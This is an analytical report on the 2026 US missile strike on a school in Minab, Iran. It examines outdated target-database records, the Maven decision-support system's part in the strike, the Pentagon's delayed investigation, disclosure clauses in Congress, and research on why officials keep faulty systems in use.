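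The analyst may also have had no power to correct the entry. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes "producers", which create authoritative records, from "contributors", which supply source material for them. The agency that analyses satellite images is a contributor, so if the analyst worked there, someone in another organisation had to read the remark and change the record. Each potential target in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the responsible agency for Minab was probably either the intelligence staff of Central Command or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

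### The database and its late replacement

The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA runs. It holds American intelligence on other countries' forces, bases and infrastructure, and hundreds of planning and intelligence tools draw on it. According to an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that Bloomberg saw, MIDB is also the national database for target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. A single wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

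GAO examined the system in 2020 and found it "unable to meet current needs". It was more than 20 years old, could not store everything that forces required, could not use machine learning, and needed its records updated by hand. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the system would remain crucial, particularly for targeting, until its replacement arrived.

That replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. The DIA began developing it in 2018 and planned to start building it in the 2020 financial year, according to Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019). MARS was meant to take in much of its data automatically, help analysts detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB did not contain. With those features, it might have compared the military record with an Iranian business listing and shown an analyst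 that they disagreed. In November 2020, however, MARS was still an experimental demonstration with one of its five modules released.

In the meantime, the DIA planned no significant upgrade of MIDB. That was reasonable as long as its replacement, MARS, arrived on time, but the move to MARS is now years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, and the April 2026 doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative one.

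GAO warned that the database was weak but did not mention wrongly labelled targets. It made one recommendation, that the DIA plan how to involve the future users of MARS. The DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, more than four years before the strike, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but the database kept the faults GAO had described. GAO had also meant to examine the cost and schedule of MARS, but pandemic restrictions kept its auditors from analysing the classified data, so they left the schedule for a later report.

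The military had dealt with outdated target data before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017, when war with North Korea looked possible, analysts began updating several thousand old targets there with new images and other intelligence. The critical ones alone took more than a year. Former officials and others described both efforts to Bloomberg anonymously. Their accounts suggest that the Pentagon knew how to update its records and how long that took.

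The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about MIDB's deficiencies, the delays and the mislabelled school. It replied that its analysts draw on all sources of intelligence.

### What Maven did with the record

Maven sits between the intelligence records and the later stages where people review a strike. It combines more than 150 data inputs into a single set of information for commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. The people who described Maven's part in the Minab strike for that story were involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously.

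They say the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault and that this left less time to choose targets. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on their list. The Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day.

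Staff used to need several hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and work out how each would serve the aims of the operation. Much of that work now took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, so the rate on the first day was about three times the average.

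If this account is right, Maven ranked the site sensibly given what the record contained. The record listed an IRGC naval facility, which was just what the planners were looking for. A program compares an old classification with a new photograph only if someone has built it to do so, even when it displays both on the same map. Because the system had 150 sources, people may have assumed it would detect a disagreement between two of them.

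The role of Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, is more doubtful. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), however, writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Bo, citing The New York Times, writes that the school strike did not necessarily involve Claude-powered tools. No public evidence shows that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

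### An alarm that may not have existed

The investigators told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. They could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault in Minab.

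Palantir has an obvious interest in that answer, but two people familiar with its contracts broadly supported it. They said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, and that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. The second claim is plausible, since an analyst preparing a strike is unlikely to have read the contract. Palantir staff also work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. It would be useful to know whether anyone asked them what Maven did and did not check.

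Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes such systems differently. She writes that they include functions that flag how recent the data is and prompt users to verify it, so using old data was a preventable failure in how the military had set the system up. She offers no evidence specific to Maven. If she is right, the staff could reasonably expect a warning, and the question is who switched it off or failed to configure it. But Maven may have had no such function, in which case the staff were relying on a warning it could not give.

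Palantir's later work makes the second possibility more likely. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company gave Maven new capabilities that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Palantir would probably not have needed to add them if Maven had already done this well.

Either way, the investigators describe an error of omission. Because the software gave no warning, a target that had been wrong for a decade looked the same as one that somebody had confirmed the week before.

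### The people who could still have caught it

In American practice, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who match targets to weapons and aims), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander. It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target.

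Most of these people work from the record. A lawyer who reads "IRGC naval facility" can judge whether such a facility is a lawful target, but has no reason to ask whether it is a school. Only a check against new evidence could have found the mistake. The doctrine provides for such a check, called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is, but it is optional. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a war. Central Command did vet targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether it used this process. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have been rechecked.

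There may have been time to check the targets. If one analyst needed an hour to compare a target with a current image and search for it online, checking 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or a working week for 25 people. Hard cases would take longer, and hundreds of locations were added to the target set only in the last weeks before the war. But the United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and nothing about Minab had changed in those weeks.

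The shortage of trained people may have been worse than the shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also calls targeting a moribund career field that declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and says he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

No civilian harm team reviewed the site either, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because, the investigators say, someone decided to leave those teams out of planning. Such reviews were routine in recent years but not mandatory. They include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which might have revealed a playground, but the investigators were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about Minab.

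### Human error or overreliance on AI

The first explanations blamed people. On 11 March The New York Times quoted officials who thought the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". A week later Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, reported that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. In September Bloomberg's sources in the investigation named overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

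| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September |
|---|---|---|
| How the site became a target | It was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades | Its old classification was never corrected, and it went into Maven as an IRGC facility |
| Maven's part | AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not known fixed ones | Maven recommended the site for the first day |
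| Why nobody caught the error | Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the record | Time was short, and some staff expected Maven to flag old data |
| Who is speaking | Unnamed; several describe normal procedure | Unnamed; involved in the internal investigation |

The two accounts agree that the mistake began with people, who put the compound on record and failed to correct the entry. Neither account describes an AI system mistaking the school for a naval base. "Human error" refers to how the record came to be wrong, while "overreliance on AI" refers to one reason it was still wrong at the time of the strike.

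The accounts do conflict over whether AI contributed at all. The September account deserves more weight here because its sources could draw on months of investigation. Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, and much of what they told him was about how targeting usually works. The Washington Post had also reported in March that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Klare's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment includes both outdated maps and an AI-generated target list with too little human supervision, though he considers AI's role in the strike unclear.

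The September account also has a gap. The investigators say that some personnel relied too much on Maven, but not that those people handled the Minab record or would have checked it by hand without Maven. Reviewers had passed over the building several times in earlier years, and nobody has suggested that they were relying on software to correct their mistakes. A slower, entirely human process might have led to the same strike.

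Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. That is probably true if someone assigns the software to check. But his sources say reviewers ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only after they notice an anomaly. If the September sources are also right, some staff were relying on the software to flag anomalies. Each check then depended on the other to start it, so an entry that looked ordinary could get past both.

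Legally, it matters less whether a person or a program made the mistake. Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify a target, and Bo argues that feeding old data into a decision-support system would itself breach that duty. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

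The new checks that Palantir built into Maven have already caught some anomalies, according to the person who described them to Bloomberg. That person did not say how many, or whether any of the sites had been on a strike list.

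## How the Pentagon and Congress responded to Minab

By 4 December 2026, nine months after American missiles hit the school in Minab, the Pentagon had apparently neither published its investigation nor publicly accepted responsibility. Members of Congress had used letters and hearings to ask for the findings. Each chamber had also put a disclosure clause into its version of the defence authorization act, the annual defence policy bill, but neither version had become law.

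### The first days

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials in the internal investigation, in an account carried by the Los Angeles Times. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a more cautious official, who said the military knew it had struck the area but needed time to verify that it had hit a school. According to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), Reuters reported on 5 March, five days after the strike, that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible.

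President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran. He claimed that Iran could have obtained the Tomahawk missile that hit the school, though it was unclear how Iran would have done so, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating.

After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. That strike was easier to investigate because it involved one missile, whereas American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. But the military had a preliminary answer about who fired at Minab within a week, so the difficulty of finding out explains little of the nine-month delay.

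### The investigation and the missing review

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a formal investigation, which began in March. His command had carried out the strike, so a general from outside it led the investigation. The team interviewed service members who had been involved and sent its findings to Central Command in April.

In the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN story of 16 July, an official attributes the further delay to the need to study the causes more, because the mistakes went back years. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the inquiry, since investigators who looked only at the last few days before the strike would have missed the old entry in the target database. It is a weaker argument for withholding what they had already established, and by September officials were saying that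 the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

The military normally assesses a noteworthy strike in three stages, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third for Minab. The military completed the first two within a week. They cover basic questions such as whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider operation. CNN's sources called the lack of a third stage unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

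Those sources gave two explanations. One was that the DIA could not do its review during the independent investigation. The other was that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job. The first explanation became less convincing after the investigators delivered their findings in April. But a DIA review would have had its own weakness, because the agency runs the database that contained the wrong entry.

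Central Command also "locked down" what the interviews had revealed, so only a few officers could see it while other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. This may have done more harm than the delay in telling the public. A commander approving targets in April needed to know that an old entry might not show a school, and could have been told in secret. It is unclear whether such a warning was sent another way.

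The official replies hardly changed over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Who replied | Reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Trump | "Mistakes are made", and nobody did it on purpose | Military Times |
| 24 June | Trump | "I don't think it was us" | Stewart and Ali |
| Late June | Hegseth | The report will come out "when the appropriate time is right" | Associated Press |
| 13 July | Pentagon official | The investigation is ongoing; no updates | Stewart and Ali |
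| 14 July | Trump | Nobody may ever be able to say what happened | Los Angeles Times |
| 16 July | Defence Department official | The investigation is ongoing; nothing further to announce | The Jerusalem Post |
| September | Pentagon spokesperson | The strike remains under investigation | Los Angeles Times |
| October | Pentagon official | The investigation is ongoing; no updates | The Straits Times |

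Trump came closest to an admission in his remark of 17 June, but he contradicted it a week later. The Pentagon's answer may have been accurate, since Central Command was still reviewing the findings in the summer. But the department can keep giving that answer until the review ends, and the command that carried out the strike has a large say in when that happens.

### Hearings and letters

Cooper told members of Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but it remained unclear how much of the report the public would see. He also testified that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The Associated Press's analysis of satellite images and maps partly supports this, since the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared an outer wall. The location helps to explain why missiles were landing nearby, but it does not explain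 why the investigation took so long.

Forty-six senators and more than 120 House members also signed letters to the Pentagon about the strike. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week. They wanted an unclassified version for the public, a briefing for Congress and a plan listing specific changes to prevent a repeat. They wrote that, if the Iranian figure of more than 175 deaths was right, the strike had killed more civilians than any other single US military incident since the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Iraq, which killed more than 400 people.

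The Pentagon told Reuters the same day that it had no updates, and the week passed without a public report. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent another letter on 8 October, which also asked about other civilian casualties in Iran. The letters put the demands on record and drew press attention, but the Pentagon did not have to answer them.

At least one Republican shared the Democrats' dissatisfaction. Mike Rounds, a senator on both the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

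### What leaks and outside inquiries established

The public learned more from leaks than from the letters and hearings. Leaks revealed the preliminary finding, the analyst's forgotten remark, Maven's role and the missing intelligence review. Lawmakers used the leaks too. Gillibrand cited Bloomberg's reporting when she called the delay "disgraceful" on 15 October.

The leaked accounts differ on what commanders were told. Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Bloomberg's sources described a remark about the site that never reached commanders. Both accounts could be true if commanders had heard that many records were old but not that this building had changed. The difference matters for judging who was at fault, because ignoring a general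 warning is a decision, whereas the remark about the school may have got lost. Only the underlying documents could show what commanders knew.

The official cited by the Associated Press supported the more specific version of that remark, saying the analyst had identified the building as a school and not just noticed changes there.

Outside researchers learned more about the victims than about the decision to strike. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. Its count is close to the Minab prosecutor's total of 156, which makes the prosecutor's figure more credible despite its source.

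The Associated Press analysed satellite images and found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound, but it could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and families feared punishment for speaking out. Even with free access to Minab, reporters could not have learned from the site who had approved the target or what information American records contained about it.

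The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran gave the most severe official judgement. Its war crime finding covered both the school strike and another American attack that day. But the mission cannot make the Pentagon hand over the target record or discipline anyone.

### Two disclosure clauses

Unlike a letter, a clause in an authorization act would bind the Pentagon. The Senate committee's version, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces, would freeze 75 per cent of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees of both chambers the unredacted Minab investigation and all relevant supporting documents. He would also have to provide the same material for three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. A Pentagon finance official would have to report on the travel money every 30 days until Hegseth complied.

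The House version comes from Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. It would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. The committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* lists reporting on the Minab investigation among the party's priorities that the committee adopted.

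The House clause has an obvious gap because its 30 days begin only when the Pentagon completes the investigation, which it has called "ongoing" since the spring. The Senate's freeze would apply to Hegseth's office as soon as the act took effect, so delaying the investigation would not postpone it.

The Senate clause has a different weakness. It freezes the money until Hegseth meets all seven of its conditions, which include unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats and a report on support for Ukraine, so handing over the Minab investigation alone would release nothing. Several of the conditions repeat requirements in existing law, which is evidence that the department does not always deliver what Congress orders. Hegseth could also travel less instead of complying. A court or negotiator might have to decide whether a partly finished file counts as "the investigation".

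Neither clause would require the Pentagon to publish anything. If the department kept the file classified, the committees could receive all of it and still be unable to tell the public what it contained. The senators who wrote in July asked for an unclassified version. A final act could combine that request with the Senate's freeze and a deadline that runs from the day the act becomes law.

The Republican-led Senate committee approved its bill, including the demand for the investigation, by 18 votes to 9 in June. A motion to begin debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Democrats were pressing hardest for the Minab report, but they also held up the bill. They objected to the level of defence spending and to the war with Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026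 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

Staff from the two armed services committees began negotiating a compromise in September, and the committees' leaders planned to meet in November. No final text appears to have been published by early December, so it is unknown whether either clause will survive. In mid-November, The Legal 500 did not list the Minab clauses among the major issues to resolve. The negotiators may have expected to agree easily on one of them, or been willing to drop both.

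The clauses could also fail if Congress runs out of time. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected Congress to settle the authorization act and defence spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding for the Pentagon runs out on 11 December. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. If the act has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress has to start again.

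### Waiting for the election

In mid-October, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg article reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest. They had not made a final decision on timing. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg, "We should acknowledge our mistakes and fix it". The Pentagon repeated that the investigation was ongoing.

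A month after the election on 3 November, the report had still not appeared. If officials were waiting only for the vote, they no longer had a reason to delay it, though the phrase "at the earliest" had set no deadline.

The Army also investigated an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March, in the first days of the war. It briefed at least three of their families on the investigation in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army has not published the report, which runs to nearly 400 heavily redacted pages. That case also took the military more than eight months, so some of the delay over Minab may be ordinary slowness. But the Army did finish the inquiry and brief families. It also had an easier message to deliver, since its investigators concluded that "every effort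 was made to prevent injury and loss of life", although some of the families disagreed.

### What changes in January

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed the Senate one. Reed signed the July letter, and the Pentagon responded that it had no updates. As chairman, he could call a hearing to ask the same questions and use a subpoena if the Pentagon refused to cooperate.

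The day after the election, Smith said that oversight of the department and the administration would be the top priority for Democrats on the House committee. He plans more public testimony from senior officials and wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. A subcommittee could be useful because the Minab case involves a database, a software contract, staff cuts and targeting procedures, which is more than members can cover in five minutes of questions each.

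The new majorities will also write the next authorization act, for 2028, but they cannot pass it alone. By 12 November the Democrats and the independents who sit with them had at least 55 Senate seats, five short of the 60 needed to end debate. The Democrats had at least 255 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. A law that forces disclosure would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Hearings would be quicker because they need neither.

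The administration will still control the classified file, but the secretary who decides on it may change. According to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 279*, The Washington Post reported in early December that Trump was asking allies about possible replacements for Hegseth, and Trump called the story false. If Trump nominated someone after 3 January, Reed's committee would hold the confirmation hearing, where senators could, before voting, ask the nominee to promise to provide the report.

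### Changes to Maven without a public finding

Palantir added its new checks to Maven without waiting for the investigation to be published. Besides flagging inconsistencies, the checks look for "factors that would disqualify a target", according to a person familiar with the work. Adding them does not necessarily contradict the company's denial of fault, because a supplier can reasonably add a safeguard that its contract did not require.

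Making a quick repair is better than waiting for a delayed report, but without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the repair addresses what went wrong. If the main failure was that two intelligence tools were not connected to the target database, a check inside Maven will help only if Maven can read those tools. If commanders ignored warnings about old data, as CNN's sources claim, they could ignore a warning from Maven too. And if staff wrongly assumed before the strike that Maven would alert them to stale information, the check gives them more reason to assume so now, and they may be less likely to look for themselves when no alert appears.

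The military has meanwhile continued to rely on Maven. By September, Bloomberg described it as a system the department had made a cornerstone of the armed forces within a year. There may be good reasons for this, since a commander without Maven would combine the same sources more slowly and make different mistakes. But the expansion means that any weakness the investigators found could now affect more users than in February.

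Central Command also held a symposium on civilian harm at its Florida headquarters in October, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Its spokesman described the event as one of the command's periodic consultations with experts. He did not announce the return of the civilian harm staff the department had cut.

The department could test Palantir's fix without publishing anything about Minab. Testers could give the updated software the school's record as it stood on 27 February, along with the images and public listings available then, and see whether it raised an alert. They would also need to measure false alarms on a sample of correctly labelled targets, because staff soon learn to dismiss alerts that are often wrong. The public does not know whether anyone has run such a test.

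## Why officials delay

Officials seldom record that they kept a system in use to protect a budget or a career, so the cases alone are poor evidence of motive. Audits of how the Pentagon buys weapons, research on accidents in other organisations and experiments on how people treat a machine's advice are more useful. They suggest that waiting can be sensible for an official even when it is wrong for everyone else, and that some officials who wait believe the system is safe.

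### A model of the choice

A model with invented numbers shows how an official's interests can differ from society's. An official hears of a possible fault in a system, which has a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm. Keeping the system running has an expected harm of 10 units (0.1 × 100). Pausing it prevents the harm, but society loses 4 units of benefit from its use, so pausing is better for society.

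The official's own potential losses are different. If they pause, they lose 3 through a missed date and angry superiors. If they carry on and the harm occurs, they lose only 5, because others share the responsibility and few people know about the warning. With a 0.1 probability of harm, their expected loss from carrying on is 0.5 (0.1 × 5), which is less than 3, so they delay the pause.

Now suppose someone put the warning in writing, with a date and the official's name. An inquiry would find it, so the official would bear a loss of 40 if harm occurred. The expected loss from waiting rises to 4, compared with 3 for pausing, so the official pauses even though the system and its fault have not changed.

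The same numbers show how likely harm must be before each party prefers a pause:

| | Cost of pausing | Cost if harm occurs | Prefers a pause when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Official, no written warning | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Official, written warning | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |

A heavier penalty would not always be better. If the official faced a penalty of 100 for any harm, they would pause whenever the chance of harm exceeded 3 per cent, including in some cases where carrying on would be better for society.

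The model assumes that the official knows the chance of harm, which is usually what people disagree about. It includes only two choices, although an official can also restrict a system or order a quick test. It leaves out conscience, although many people would accept some damage to their careers to keep soldiers alive. It also assumes that the warning is written. An official who stands to lose 40 because of a memo has a reason to prefer warnings by telephone, and subordinates may learn to give them that way.

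### What makes a pause expensive

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a budget process that encourages the Pentagon to award large contracts quickly and commit the money before another programme gets it. Officials too often measure success by money spent instead of equipment delivered. Programmes pass early reviews on optimistic assumptions and keep up the appearance of being on track.

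GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found programmes that had postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates, even though major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. An official who pauses such a programme has to give up a date that superiors are still reporting. The pressure not to pause is greater when the date is close and public, as it was for the Navy's drone boats. GAO's evidence concerns programmes and budgets, so it is only an inference that officials' careers suffer in the same way.

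Buying equipment before testing ends makes a pause even more disruptive, because it then leaves equipment idle and interrupts production and training. The US Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, but most of the developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Germany also ordered its attack drones before they had qualified for service.

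The US Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that fell short of soldiers' needs. It refused to issue them, which shows that officials can still reject equipment after buying it early, but it had already paid for them, and most will go into storage. The Space Force took even longer to stop a new control system for GPS satellites, which it cancelled in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

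The Pentagon's faster route for buying weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition", is meant to take no more than five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with technologies that still needed development. In February 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office had only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff told GAO (2026) they worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid some required tests.

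The office's full list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, which supports Kane and Chaudhry's figure of nearly 100 dropped programmes. Some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO found that checks had been reduced, but it did not confirm any case of a system reaching troops with an undetected fault.

Dependence on one supplier also makes a pause more disruptive, because the ministry may have no alternative. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts do not secure the rights. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced AI models on its most secret networks from one to eight. That should make it easier to drop a faulty model, but it helps less with a platform that many other tools depend on, such as Anduril's data layer in the Army's command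 network.

Some officials later work for companies whose products they once bought. Even without a job offer, an official may want to stay on good terms with a likely employer. But companies also hire former officials for their expertise, so a later job is weak evidence that an earlier decision was improper.

### What makes harm cheap for the official

An official bears less of the blame when several organisations share responsibility. The supplier answers for the software, another agency for the data and the commander for the decision. Each can plausibly say that someone else should have caught the mistake, as happened after the Minab strike. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that senior procurement officials and contractors made software choices that "set end-users up to fail". By the time the system fails in a user's hands, the people who made those choices may have moved to other jobs.

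New policy does not always make responsibility clearer. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not identify an office to do this work or direct any money to it.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object. A fault in a weapon is often a legitimate secret, because an enemy could exploit it. But a tester who lacks the right clearance, or a secure room to read the file in, cannot challenge the official's judgement. GAO found that cuts to secure workspace at the operational test office made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes. The halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Secrecy can even prevent people outside the ministry from learning what a criticism is about, as with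 the inspector general's recommendation on Maven.

Some people never report problems because they fear retaliation. In a 2010 survey of US civil servants by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had faced threats or reprisals. The survey relied on employees' own accounts and did not cover soldiers. Colleagues who hear such accounts may keep quiet, especially after a public dismissal like that of the Pentagon's former chief of civilian harm assessments.

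People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equivalent, a consistent finding in the psychological research that Kahn and colleagues review. If an official withdraws an air-defence system and a missile then kills soldiers, everyone can see which decision exposed them. If the official leaves a faulty system running and it kills someone, there may be no record of who decided to keep it running, or when.

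Fear of legal or political blame can encourage a pause before anyone is hurt, but after harm occurs it gives officials a reason to delay disclosure. In the model, raising the penalty from 5 to 40 makes an official more willing to pause, but the official then faces eight times the penalty for admitting the warning later. An earlier accusation can make the admission even harder, as Britain's defence ministry found after blaming the Chinook's dead pilots.

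### How a known fault comes to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) explains how people can keep using something they know to be flawed without weighing their careers against other people's lives. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping from its boosters. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

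Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", much like the official in the model. Engineers could not monitor the seals in flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA began to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance".

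A run of safe returns is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24). The earlier flights also provided little evidence about the risk of launching in weather as cold as it was that day.

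On Vaughan's account, the written warning in the model is not always enough to make an official act. An official who sincerely believes that the chance of harm is 1 per cent expects to lose only 0.4 by waiting (0.01 × 40), and so still waits. The warning has to change what the official believes as well as what they stand to lose. Vaughan's explanation still includes an incentive, the pressure to keep flying. She also found that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and that people explained away test results they did not want. Israeli officers describe a similar drift in how they checked Lavender's selections.

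In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged its wing. The investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger, so even a famous disaster and a public inquiry had not prevented a repetition.

Organisations learn even less from near-accidents because these leave no victims and often prompt no inquiry. In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined dangerous incidents involving American nuclear weapons and found that poor understanding, political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what people learned from them. His summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, attributes poor learning to "parochial interests", meaning that members of an organisation protect their own part of it. A unit can avoid criticism by not reporting a near-accident, and can still believe that its safeguards worked.

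Sagan also warns that adding safeguards can create hidden "common-mode failures", in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, three reviewers offer little extra protection if they all read the same wrong record. The parts of a nuclear command system also depend closely on each other, so one failure can quickly cause more.

Other scholars are more optimistic, and argue that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes can make organisations that handle dangerous technology highly reliable. No American nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which gives their view some support. Sagan replies that many faults remain hidden, and that a good record does not reveal how much was due to luck. His point about learning is easier to apply to conventional weapons, where near-accidents are more common. The US Army, for example, leaves the harmless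 F-16 incident out of its count of Patriot friendly-fire cases.

### How people treat a machine's advice

An official's estimate of the risk also depends on how much they trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues tested West Point cadets using an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier run with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look.

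The researchers randomly varied whether the advice that followed was right and whether the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

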